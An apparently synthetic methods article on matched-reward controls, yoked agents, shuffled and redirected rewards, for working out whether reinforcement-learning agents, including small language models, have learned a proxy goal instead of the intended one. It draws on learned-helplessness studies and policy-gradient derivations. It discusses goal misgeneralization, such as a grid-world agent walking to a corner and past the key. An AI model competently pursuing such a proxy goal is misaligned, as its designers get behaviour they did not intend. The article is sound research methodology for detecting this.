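# Matched-reward controls for identifying proxy goals in reinforcement-learning agents

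## Reward frequency, reward contingency and the goals agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that turns observations into a probability for each available action. The designers choose what earns reward, hoping that an agent that collects plenty of it will have learned to bring about the outcome they had in mind, called the intended goal.

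An agent that earns high reward in training may go left at a junction because its rewards depended on going left, because the untrained network already tended to go left, or because a steady supply of reward strengthened whatever the agent happened to be doing early on. A matched-reward control helps to tell these explanations apart. It is a second agent that receives the same amount, rate or sequence of reward as the trained agent, but experimenters remove or redirect the dependence of reward on action. If the control goes left just as often, the dependence was not needed to produce the habit.

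### Frequency and contingency

Reward frequency is how often reward arrives, whatever the agent does. Reward contingency is how much the chance of reward changes with the action taken. Psychologists put a number on contingency by subtracting one probability from another, a measure that *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes as standard and writes as ΔP:

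ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no such action)

Suppose an agent presses each of two buttons, A and B, half the time. If A gives a reward with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the contingency for A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the overall rate of reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If both buttons give a reward with probability 0.5, the contingency falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but the overall rate is still 0.5. A thousand presses would earn about 500 rewards under either schedule, so you could not distinguish the schedules by counting rewards.

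Many learning algorithms respond differently to the two schedules because they compare each reward with a running estimate of what the situation usually yields, then adjust the policy in proportion to the difference. That estimate settles near 0.5 under both schedules. When the buttons differ, pressing A yields 0.4 more than the estimate on average and pressing B yields 0.4 less, so the policy moves towards A. When both buttons yield 0.5, the average difference is zero for each, so the updates don't consistently favour either button. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a hypothesis paper that links reinforcement learning to behavioural treatment for autism, describes the same mechanism, in which rewards that come without the target action raise the value of the whole setting and so shrink the update that follows the action.

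Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, drew a square whose axes are the probability of reward when the animal makes a response and the probability when it doesn't. If reward always follows the response and never comes without it, the point lies at one corner of the square. If reward comes half the time with the response and a fifth of the time without it, the point lies inside. On the diagonal the two probabilities are equal, so responding doesn't change the chance of reward, whether that chance is 0.1 or 0.9. Reward can therefore go from rare to constant while contingency stays at zero. Maier and Seligman called an outcome uncontrollable when the two probabilities are equal for every response the animal makes.

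With more than two actions, the second probability averages over all the agent's other actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. The contingency for one action can therefore change when the agent changes how often it takes the others, even if the reward rule stays the same.

The reward rate also changes as the agent learns. In the two-button case, the schedules matched at 0.5 only because the agent pressed both buttons equally often. Once it has learned to press A 95 per cent of the time, it earns reward on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 of its presses, while a control agent on the flat schedule still earns reward on 0.5. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, faced a version of this problem when training 57 rats to press a lever for water. He set the chance of water in each second separately for responding and not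 responding. This kept the contingency fixed however fast a rat pressed, but the amount of water still rose with pressing when pressing was more likely to produce water than not pressing. To hold the amount fixed too, an experimenter can use yoking, which means recording the rewards one learner earns and delivering them to another.

### The key and the corner

The cause of a behaviour is distinct from the goal behind it, as a hypothetical example shows. A designer trains an agent in a grid-world, a board of squares on which the agent moves. Each training episode starts the agent on a random square and places a key in the top-right corner. The agent earns a reward when it reaches the key. After enough training, the agent walks to the top-right corner from wherever it starts.

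The intended goal is the key. The corner is a proxy goal, meaning an outcome that coincided with the intended one in training and that the agent pursues when the two differ. The designer can check whether the agent has learned the proxy by running a probe episode, an unrewarded test in which the two goals require different behaviour. In this example, putting the key in the bottom-left corner is enough. An agent that walks past the key to the empty corner shows goal misgeneralization, which is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations despite a correct training reward. The reward here was correct because the agent earned it only by reaching the key.

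Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit examples of such failures in deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the failure in procedurally generated grid-worlds under domain randomization, the standard practice of training on randomly varied environments. Methods that choose training environments by regret, the gap between the reward the agent earned and what it could have earned, prevented the failure more reliably there, but not always.

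"Goal" has a behavioural meaning in this work. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), following Langosco and colleagues, uses "behavioral objective" for the goal that a policy appears to optimise in a new environment. In this sense, the agent has the corner as its goal if it keeps reaching the corner competently, from varied starts and in situations where reaching the key would take different steps. This can be tested by watching the agent, but it does not show whether anything inside the network represents the corner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and discusses misaligned goals as internally represented, which would need a different kind of evidence.

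Competence matters to the definition because an agent that bumps into walls when the key moves has failed to transfer its skills, and its behavior is not evidence of any goal. Failures of skill and of goal may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem* describes an agent that plans with separate models of its environment and of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the environment model can make things worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more capably.

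Even the behavioural notion is hard to make exact. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system, that it is an agent optimising some objective or that it is a device with no objective. They conceded that a useful prior over objectives is hard to specify and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Such a definition is hardly necessary for the grid-world, because the two candidate objectives would lead the agent to opposite corners.

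To explain the walk to the top right, an experimenter must find out whether the contingency caused the behaviour and, if it did, which goal the agent learned from it. A yoked agent helps answer the first question. It receives the same rewards as the trained agent, in the same order, wherever it walks. The trained agent is called the contingent agent because its rewards depend on its own actions. If the yoked agent wanders about the board while the contingent agent heads for the top right, the dependence of reward on action made the difference. But this result doesn't show whether the contingent agent learned to seek the key or the corner. Every rewarded visit to the key was also a visit to the corner, and the yoked agent would be expected to wander in either case.

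### Dogs with and without control

The best-known yoked experiment, reported in Seligman and Maier's *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group were strapped into a harness and given 64 electric shocks without warning, about a minute and a half apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head, and otherwise the shock stopped after 30 seconds. The yoked group received shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel had no effect on the shocks. The third group was not put in the harness.

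A day later all the dogs had ten trials in a shuttle box, a chamber divided in two by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. A dog that jumped the barrier before the shock began avoided it, and one that jumped during the shock ended it. If the dog had not jumped within 60 seconds of the lights dimming, the trial stopped.

| Group | Mean time to jump (seconds) | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs shocked without escape on 9 or 10 trials |
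|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.00 | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.22 | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No harness | 25.93 | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The yoked dogs did significantly worse than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. Shock alone could not explain the difference, because the escape group had received a comparable amount. When Seligman and Maier retested the six worst-affected dogs a week later, five failed on every trial.

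How comparable the groups were depends on how the shocks were matched, which later accounts tend to simplify. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes a one-to-one pairing in which a press by the escape dog also ended its partner's shock. In the procedure printed in 1967, the experimenters instead set each yoked shock to the escape group's mean duration on that trial. Every yoked dog therefore got the same series of shortening shocks, 226 seconds in all, which did not necessarily match what any particular escape dog had received. The experimenters had also dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn the panel press. They tested one of these in the shuttle box and it escaped normally, which is only slight reassurance.

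Each comparison between the groups tests the effect of different factors. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine, while comparing it with water also includes the effects of every other compound in the coffee. In the 1967 experiment, the yoked dogs correspond to the decaffeinated coffee, since they differ from the escape dogs only in their control over the shock. The dogs that skipped the harness differ from the yoked dogs in both shock and confinement. Seligman and Maier separated these two factors in their second experiment by keeping one group in the harness for 90 minutes without any shock. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a reference agent, a copy that goes through the same procedure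 without reward learning and so shows how the agent behaves without it.

The second experiment also tested dogs that had first learned to escape in the shuttle box. A later session of inescapable shock did little harm to their escape behaviour. Seligman and Maier then tested nine more dogs whose first shuttle-box shocks ended on a preset schedule, whatever the dogs did. This early experience did not protect them, so the protection in the first group came from having been able to end the shock.

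Seligman and Maier explained this effect, called learned helplessness, using the same two probabilities as ΔP. They proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was no more likely to end when they responded than when they did not. On this account, the dogs expected the same in the shuttle box and lost the incentive to try.

Almost fifty years later, the same two researchers wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016) that the original theory "got it backwards". In their revised account, passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, but an animal can learn that it has control. Baratta and colleagues describe the biology, based mostly on studies of male rats that could stop tail shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity. When the animal can stop the shock,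 circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this control and reduce the activity of those cells.

The dogs' scores are consistent with yoked dogs learning helplessness, but also with shock making every dog passive and control cancelling the effect. Both accounts predict that the yoked dogs will do worse than the other two groups, and by the same amount. Baratta and colleagues acknowledge that the original work never considered that control itself might have produced the difference. They changed their minds because of experiments that intervened on the proposed mechanism. For instance, destroying the brainstem region or blocking its activity removed the later effects of inescapable shock. The 1967 design did establish that control over the shocks affected later behaviour, but the original interpretation was wrong about what the animals had learned and which animals had learned it.

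Helplessness research is an awkward precedent for inferring an agent's goal from a yoked comparison, though the yoked group has a somewhat different role there. Maier and Seligman noted in 1976 that it is the experimental group and the other groups are its controls. In a study of goals, the contingent agent is the main subject and the yoked agent is the comparison. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applies the design to yoked copies of a language model, but to measure how quickly they learn a later task. Nobody appears to have published a yoked experiment designed to distinguish a proxy goal from an intended one.

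## Choosing what the control agent shares with the trained agent

Yoking is one of several ways to match reward. An experimenter can match it more loosely, by copying only the average rate, or more tightly, by also making both agents take the same actions. The choice matters because a trained agent differs from an untrained one in the number and order of rewards it has collected, the actions it has practised, and the rule that tied the rewards to those actions. An experimenter can rule out one of these features as the explanation for the trained agent's behaviour only if the control agent shares it.

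### Five ways to match reward

The loosest control is random reward. After each action, the training program rewards the control agent with a probability equal to the contingent agent's average reward rate. This reward is uninformative, meaning it is statistically independent of what the agent did. Behaviour analysts use a similar procedure called noncontingent reinforcement. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes it as delivering something known to work as a reward, at fixed or varying times, regardless of what the subject does. Analysts use it both as an experimental control and as a treatment for problem behaviour.

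In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with coin-toss rewards. They proved that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct if every toss is independent of the question, the answer and the training history. Replacing the program that checks answers with any other checker would not change the distribution of training runs. The same argument applies to the grid-world with the key in the corner, where the control's rewards would look the same whether the designer meant to reward reaching the key or reaching the corner. The proof also requires that correctness play no part in decisions about training. An experimenter who stops the control at its best test score, or keeps only the best of several runs, reintroduces information about correctness.

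Two agents with the same average reward rate can still differ in when they receive rewards. A contingent agent usually earns more as it learns, so a coin with a constant weight rewards the control too often early on and too rarely later. The experimenter can adjust the weight during training, but the number of rewards in each batch will still vary by chance. That variation matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

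Suppose exactly two of the contingent agent's eight responses earn a reward in every group. If a coin with a 0.25 chance of heads decides each of the control's rewards, only 31 per cent of the control's groups contain exactly two rewards. Another 10 per cent contain none, so all the advantages in those groups are zero and the control learns nothing from them.

A shuffled-reward control removes this mismatch by randomly reassigning the rewards within a batch. Gwak and Ritter (2026) recommend this kind of control for their own experiments in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small language model with a reward for agreeing with the majority answer, plus a small bonus based on the model's token-by-token uncertainty. Their control drew the bonus scores at random, which did not reproduce the ties and spread of the real scores. Permuting the real bonuses among the majority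 responses in a group would preserve the mean, the standard deviation and the distribution of advantages.

Their analysis shows why even a tiny bonus needs this care. When all eight responses agree, they receive the same ordinary reward, which produces no update. A bonus of at most 0.05 breaks the tie. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales the small differences up to advantages of normal size, and it does the same when the bonuses are random.

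A shuffle can also preserve other features of the task. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shuffles a teacher model's choices instead of rewards. Its basic shuffle keeps the overall frequency of each choice but breaks the link between each prompt and the teacher's choice. A stricter version also matches how often the teacher departed from the original model's choice within each band of difficulty. The equivalent for rewards would be to shuffle only among episodes of similar difficulty.

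Shuffling rewards within a batch can leave some contingency if the control's own actions earned them. If left turns are rewarded, a batch with more left turns contains more reward overall, so the left turns in it receive more on average even after the shuffle. Subtracting the batch's own mean removes this leftover signal, but subtracting a long-running average leaves it at 1/*n* of its original strength in a batch of *n* independent actions. Giving the control shuffled rewards from the contingent agent avoids the problem.

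In strict yoking, the control receives each of the contingent agent's rewards at the same point in training, which preserves the streaks and upward trend in the rewards. In Schulz's first experiment, one copy of a language model earned a reward with probability 0.9 after a particular pair of answers and 0.1 after any other pair. Its yoked twin received the same rewards, episode by episode. The twins soon behaved differently. Across eight pairs of twins, the contingent copies gave the favoured answers in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and the yoked copies in 634, so any later difference between the twins could come from what they had practised.

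Reassigning reward rules out that explanation because both agents train on the same scripted actions. In Schulz's second experiment, two of the eight scripted episodes in each update contained the target answers, and each copy received exactly two rewards. One copy was always rewarded on the target episodes, and the other was rewarded on episodes chosen without regard to the answers. The drawback is that neither copy chooses its own actions, so the procedure is reward-weighted training on fixed answers, not ordinary reinforcement learning.

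Gwak and Ritter similarly held responses fixed when they trained two models on 2,967 correct answers. They gave more weight to answers with higher uncertainty-based scores when training one model, and weighted all answers equally for the other. The average weight for each prompt was one in both cases. The score-weighted model did 1.93 percentage points better across four benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.44. Differences in training material can't explain the gap, because both models were trained on the same answers.

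Redirected reward is the only one of the five controls in which the control agent's reward depends on its own behaviour. The control agent earns as much as the contingent agent, but for different behaviour. With two buttons, A and B, one agent could be rewarded with probability 0.9 for pressing A and 0.1 for pressing B, and the other could have the probabilities reversed. If both start with no preference, they should learn at the same speed and earn about the same amount. When one behaviour is harder to learn, the experimenter has to equalise reward in some other way.

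In *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, Reed (2020) matched reward rates across two schedules for 40 people who pressed a space bar for points. On one schedule, each press had a one-in-thirty chance of earning points. The program recorded the gaps between rewards and used them as waiting times on the second schedule, where a press earned points only after the wait was over. Reward rates in the last block were nearly identical, at 17.88 and 17.77. Half the participants counted backwards aloud while pressing, and they pressed faster on the chance-based schedule. The others pressed at about the same speed on both. So people can earn equal reward under different contingencies and still behave alike. The chance-based schedule always came first in each pair, so order may have contributed to the difference in the counting group.

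### A reference agent and a clone

The five controls all receive reward. Two companions go without it and help to explain any gap between a control and the contingent agent.

Schulz switched off reward learning for the reference agent, so its copies made only the supervised update that all the copies used to keep an older skill in practice. Without a reference agent, an experimenter who finds that the contingent agent goes left more often than the yoked agent can't tell which agent's behavior changed.

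Hunter and colleagues would classify a reference agent as a null treatment-control if the experimenter expects its behaviour to stay the same. Such a control can expose a fault in the procedure. They cite a brain-stimulation study in which response accuracy changed significantly in some people who received no intervention, so a similar change after stimulation called for caution. Similarly, if a reference agent starts going left more often, something other than reward is changing the policy.

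Hunter and colleagues also describe controls that should produce an effect. In their example, researchers screen for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective structure, and use an antibiotic already known to do this as the control. An agent with redirected reward can be this kind of control. If it fails to learn its own rewarded behaviour, the training was probably too weak for us to conclude much from the yoked agent's failure to learn.

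Schulz trained each clone to imitate the answers that its contingent copy had given, in the same order but without the episode-by-episode rewards. If the clone then behaves like the contingent copy, practising those actions was enough to produce the behaviour. Imitation makes every copied action more likely, including early mistakes, whereas reward learning makes some actions less likely. A difference in behaviour between the clone and the contingent copy may therefore be partly due to the different training rule.

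| Control | Holds fixed | Leaves free | What a difference from the contingent agent would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Average reward rate | Number of rewards per batch, their order, the actions | Something beyond the average rate matters, either the contingency or the pattern of reward |
| Shuffled reward | The set of rewards in each batch | Which action gets which reward, the actions | The contingency matters, or the order of rewards within a batch does |
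| Replayed reward (yoked agent) | Every reward and its place in the stream | The actions | The contingency matters, directly or through the practice it produces |
| Reassigned reward | The actions, their order and the number of rewards | Which actions the rewards follow | The contingency matters even when practice is equal |
| Redirected reward | Amount or rate of reward | Which behaviour earns it, the actions | The particular contingency matters |
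| Reference agent | The procedure apart from reward learning | The actions | Reward learning of some kind matters |
| Clone | The contingent agent's actions and their order | The training rule, which uses no reward | Reward adds something beyond practice, or imitation trains differently |

### Why frequency alone should do nothing on average

Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO, update the policy using two quantities. One is the reward *r*. The other is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, often called the score, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that action more likely. If π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, the expected update in that state is proportional to:

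E[r × ∇ log π(a|s)]

The expected value of a product equals the covariance of the two quantities plus the product of their means:

E[r × score] = Cov(r, score) + E[r] × E[score]

The mean score is zero because the action probabilities always add up to one:

E[score] = Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) uses the same identity to show that subtracting a baseline, such as the usual reward in a state, does not bias the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Here, reward frequency enters through E[r], which is multiplied by zero, so only the covariance is left. When reward is independent of the action given the state, the covariance is zero, and so is the expected update.

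Models of learning in the brain give a similar result. In *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation*, the expected change in a connection for a given stimulus is proportional to the covariance between reward and neural activity. But neural activity does not average zero automatically, as the score does, so a synapse has to subtract a mean. According to *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, a synapse will tend to keep strengthening if it subtracts the mean incompletely. The argument that frequency has no effect therefore depends on the learning rule and does not apply to every learner. In Reed's experiments, for example, how often people began a burst of pressing tended to follow the reward rate.

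The two-button task makes the calculation concrete. Let *p* be the probability of pressing A, and let the policy have one parameter, the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). The score is 1 − *p* when the agent presses A and −*p* when it presses B. Weighting each by how often it occurs and how often it pays gives the expected gradient on the logit:

p(1 − p) × [P(reward | A) − P(reward | B)]

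The term in brackets is ΔP, the measure of contingency. If the agent presses each button half the time and the reward chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected gradient is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A yoked agent receives a reward with probability 0.5 whichever button it presses, so its expected gradient is 0.25 × 0 = 0. Suppose its partner improves until 86 per cent of presses produce a reward. The yoked agent's presses of A now add 0.215 to its expected gradient and its presses of B subtract 0.215, so the gradient is still zero.

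Because the expected gradient is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), an agent that already presses A 99 per cent of the time has an expected gradient of about 0.008 under the same reward chances, roughly a twenty-fifth of the earlier figure. It would behave much like its yoked partner for a long time, even though its rewards depend strongly on its actions. A comparison is more likely to detect contingency if the starting policy tries both actions fairly often.

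### The drift that remains

Even when the average update is zero, an individual yoked agent's logit can change. Suppose the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from each reward, and the agent is equally likely to press A or B. Before multiplying by the learning rate, a rewarded press of A or an unrewarded press of B raises the logit by 0.25, and the other two combinations lower it by 0.25. The variance of each gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the variance of the reward, or 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

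These pushes accumulate as a random walk. After 100 single-press updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the yoked agent's logit would typically be about 0.25 from its starting value. About two thirds of yoked agents would press A between 44 and 56 per cent of the time. A contingent agent that followed its average update would reach a logit of about 1.6 and press A 83 per cent of the time. Drift would be much easier to mistake for learning with fewer updates or a smaller contingency.

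*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) derives a more general form of the variance, in which the reward's variance multiplies the square of the summed scores. If the reward is always zero or one, its variance peaks at 0.25 when half the rewards are one and falls to about 0.12 when 86% are, so a yoked agent should drift less as its partner's success rate rises past 0.5. GRPO largely cancels this effect by dividing by the reward's standard deviation. In an algorithm with no baseline, the noise depends on the average squared reward instead of the variance, so frequent reward makes updates noisier even if the reward never varies.

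In one condition, Mao and colleagues trained a language model 16 times on a fixed set of answers with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5 per cent and rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but one run finished at 80 per cent. Because runs can differ this much, we could conclude little from a single control agent that strongly prefers going left.

### What the zero result assumes

The calculation above holds only under conditions that ordinary training often breaks:

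- Reward must be independent of the action, given the state and the training history. This includes indirect routes, such as an action that prolongs the episode and so collects more of the scheduled rewards.
- The current policy must choose the actions. On a fixed script the scores need not average zero, so the algorithm has to subtract the mean reward to restore the result.
- Any baseline must not depend on the action.
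- The algorithm must not clip its updates. Clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing an action's probability, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that it made a language model's outputs less varied under random reward.
- Updates must be small. Chen and colleagues calculate that larger unclipped updates tend to make a two-action policy more decisive if it starts with *p* between 0.176 and 0.824, and less decisive outside that range.
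- Actions must cost nothing, and no other part of the training objective may favour one of them. Schulz charged 0.2 for answering B on the first turn, and the yoked copies learned to avoid it.
- The timing of reward must not be linked to the agent's state in a way that the algorithm could mistake for a consequence of its actions.

Researchers can detect the effect of other terms in the objective by using a reference agent that keeps those terms. If that agent makes no reward-driven updates, they also need a control that receives uninformative reward to detect the effects of clipping or large updates.

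### Matching reward in longer tasks

In the button task, every action has its own reward. In longer tasks, a policy-gradient method credits each action with all the rewards that come after it, as *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) explains. In a ten-step episode, a single reward affects the credit for two actions if it comes at step 2 and all ten if it comes at step 10. If rewards are not discounted and each score varies by the same amount, a random reward at step 10 contributes five times as much variance to the update as one at step 2. Two agents can therefore receive the same total reward but drift at quite different rates, so the timing of reward within an episode may need matching as well.

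Reward size can matter for the same reason. An agent that receives 1 at every step and an agent that receives 10 at a randomly chosen tenth of its steps both average 1 per step, but the reward variance is 0 for the first and 9 for the second. Replaying the reward stream preserves these sizes, but a coin flip matched only on average reward does not.

Episode length is harder to share. In the grid-world, an episode might end when the contingent agent reaches the key. If the yoked agent took longer to reach the key, it might run out of recorded rewards. If it reached the key sooner and its episode ended there, it would miss some of them, and its actions would again affect how much reward it received. Ending both episodes at the same step solves this, but the yoked agent may then spend little time in the part of the board that the experimenter cares about.

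Matching the states in which reward arrives can restore the contingency that yoking is supposed to remove. Suppose the contingent agent always gets its reward in the top-right corner, and the experimenter gives the yoked agent its rewards there too. The yoked agent can then get reward by walking to the corner. Delivering its rewards according to time rather than location avoids this, but the two agents may then receive reward in different states. To match both states and actions, the experimenter has to train both agents on the same recorded walks and reassign the rewards among those walks.

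Clock-based delivery can still cause errors in an algorithm that estimates the value of each state. If reward tends to arrive late in an episode, and the yoked agent tends to be in the middle of the board by then, the algorithm may give the middle a high value. It could then reinforce moves towards the middle even though they never affected the reward. Estimating value from both the time step and the position would make this mistake less likely.

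The problem is simpler for language models trained with GRPO. A response usually gets one reward at the end, and all its tokens share the same advantage, so the experimenter doesn't need to match the timing of rewards within a response. The experimenter still has to match the rewards within each group and should check response length, because a longer response contributes more tokens to the update.

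### Choosing a control from the claim

A good way to choose is to write the claim in the form "because of X rather than Y". The control should have Y and lack X, and otherwise be as similar as possible to the trained agent. Suppose the claim is that an agent walks to the top-right corner because its rewards depended on reaching the key. If the rival explanation is that the untrained network already tended to go that way, the experimenter needs a reference agent. If the rival explanation is that steady reward strengthened an early habit, replayed reward is the natural choice, since coin-flip rewards with the same average could lack a pattern present in the original rewards.

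If practice is the rival explanation, reassigned reward tests it better than a clone does, because the trained and control agents use the same learning rule. But practice can also be part of the effect being studied, since in ordinary training contingency changes behaviour partly by changing what the agent practises. An experimenter who wants to measure the whole effect of contingency should therefore let the two agents' actions differ.

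A yoked agent can't show whether the trained agent learned to seek the key or the corner. Distinguishing the two requires redirected reward. The control should earn as much reward as the trained agent, but for reaching the corner in episodes where the key is somewhere else.

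## Running a yoked comparison from start to finish

Schulz's two experiments on small language models cover every step of a yoked comparison, from copying the model to analysing the results pair by pair. Schulz tested whether a model that had controlled its rewards in one round of training would learn faster in the next, and calls this learning speed plasticity. An experimenter interested in proxy goals could follow the same steps up to the test, then run probe episodes instead of further training.

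### Copying one checkpoint

The experimenter first makes two copies of a checkpoint, which is a saved set of network weights. The copies are identical until training starts, and after that only the reward rule and the random draws can make them differ. This avoids a problem with yoked pairs of animals, where differences between the two individuals can bias the result however many pairs the experimenter runs.

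Schulz started from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion parameters, and used a game written as text. The prompt named a room and asked for A or B on each of two turns, with a reward only after the second. Before the comparison, Schulz trained the model with 128 supervised updates, which push a model towards answers the experimenter supplies. It learned to answer B then A in this game and A then B in a second game set in another room.

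The contingent copies would later earn rewards for answering B then A, so those rewards supported a habit the model already had. This setup suits a study of post-training, the later stage of training that adjusts a language model's existing behaviour, better than a study of how a habit first arises.

The experimenter must also keep the rest of the training the same for both twins. Every copy trained for 64 updates of eight plays each, with the same optimizer and learning rate. Training could change only the feed-forward blocks in the last four of the model's 28 layers. Each update included supervised rehearsal that pushed every copy towards A then B in the second game. This rehearsal had the same weight as the reward learning, and the reference agents trained on nothing else.

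### Recording and replaying the rewards

While the contingent copy trains, the program logs each reward with its update number and its place in the batch, so that the yoked copy can receive it at the same point in training. In Experiment 1, answering B then A earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and any other pair of answers earned it with probability 0.1. Both copies used the same update rule, which compared the reward from each play with the average reward from the other seven plays in the batch.

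Only the rewards should pass from one agent to the other. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a passive agent on all the data that an active partner generated while playing Atari games. The passive agent generally failed to learn games that its partner had learned from the same data. Even when the passive agent started with a copy of the active agent's trained weights, it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

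The rewards in those recordings depended on the recorded actions, but the passive agent took no actions of its own. If an experimenter replays whole episodes to the control but lets the contingent agent act, the control's handicap from not acting will look like an effect of contingency.

A yoked control can also use signals recorded from the same agent instead of a partner. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained agents to coordinate by exchanging tokens, with a feedback line that echoed an agent's own message back to it. In their yoked control, the line carried a token from a different episode of the same agent, which preserved the line's statistics but broke its relation to the current episode. Doing this with rewards would avoid pairing two agents, but the control's total reward would then depend on its own behaviour and might not match the contingent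 agent's total.

The 0.2 penalty for answering B on the first turn represented the effort of pressing the panel in the dog experiments. For the contingent copies, B then A was still worth choosing because it earned an average of 0.7 after the penalty, compared with 0.1 for A then A. A yoked copy received the same rewards whatever it answered, so answering B first only reduced its total by 0.2.

The yoked copies gave the favoured answers in 634 of their 4,096 plays, compared with 4,039 for the contingent copies. They answered A then A 2,369 times, compared with 23 for the contingent copies. Because the starting model already answered B then A, most of this gap must have come from the yoked copies losing that habit.

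The cost probably accounted for much of what the yoked copy learned. At the contingent copies' success rate, about 89 per cent of plays earned a reward, so all eight plays earned one in roughly two batches out of five. In those batches the rewards were equal, so the reward part of the yoked copy's update was zero and it could learn only from the cost. Schulz left the cost out of Experiment 2 so that the control's answers would have no consequences.

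### Checking that reward and action are independent

Yoking should bring the control's contingency to zero, but a programming mistake, such as pairing rewards with the wrong agent's log, could leave some contingency in place. A check that calculates ΔP for the yoked agent over the whole of training can wrongly indicate such a mistake, because the reward rate and the agent's habits both change over time.

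Suppose the contingent agent earns reward on 50 per cent of its episodes in the first half of training and 90 per cent in the second. Its yoked partner happens to turn left 50 per cent of the time in the first half and 20 per cent in the second. Within each half, the yoked agent's reward doesn't depend on its action. Over the whole run, left turns earn reward 61 per cent of the time and other turns 75 per cent, because the agent makes fewer left turns when reward is more common. The pooled ΔP is about −0.13 even though the yoking worked.

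The experimenter should instead compare rewards for different actions within each update, then average those differences across updates. Shuffling the rewards within each update a few thousand times shows the range of average differences that chance would produce. If the real average is far outside that range, the replay has probably gone wrong.

### Adding the companions and clearing the slate

Reference agents and clones should start from the same checkpoints as the pairs they accompany and train for the same number of updates. Schulz ran the reference copies on eight more starting checkpoints, with a new pair of contingent and yoked agents on each.

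Before the test, the experimenter has to remove anything besides the weights that could carry information over from training. A language model can read its history if the prompt still contains it, so Schulz cleared the prompt. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, stores running averages of past gradients, which affect the size of later steps, so every copy began the test with a fresh optimizer.

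The scale of the weights also matters, because shrinking the weights going into a hidden unit and enlarging the weights coming out of it can change how fast the network trains without changing what it outputs. Schulz therefore put every hidden unit's incoming weights on a common scale and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. For probe episodes with no further training, the optimizer and the scale of the weights wouldn't matter, but clearing the prompt still would.

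### What the first experiment found

The test was a new game with the letters X and Y as answers. Each copy learned it in four separate runs, one towards each possible pair of answers, and then repeated the runs with the letters swapped. The score was expected reward minus expected cost, calculated directly from the copy's answer probabilities, so it had no sampling noise. A copy's gain was its average score over six measurements, taken between updates 1 and 32, minus its score before training on the test game began.

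The contingent copies gained 0.0402 more units of reward than their yoked counterparts. On two of the four targets, they started 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind in the probability of giving the target answers, but after four updates they led by 9.66 and 12.21 percentage points. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so the earlier training had changed how fast the copies learned but not their final performance.

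| Comparison | Units | Mean difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | Positive differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked, original checkpoint | 8 pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | 8 of 8 |
| Contingent minus yoked, further checkpoints | 8 checkpoints, 3 pairs each | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 | 8 of 8 |
| Contingent minus yoked, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 checkpoints | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 | 4 of 4 |
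| Contingent minus reference | 8 checkpoints | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 |
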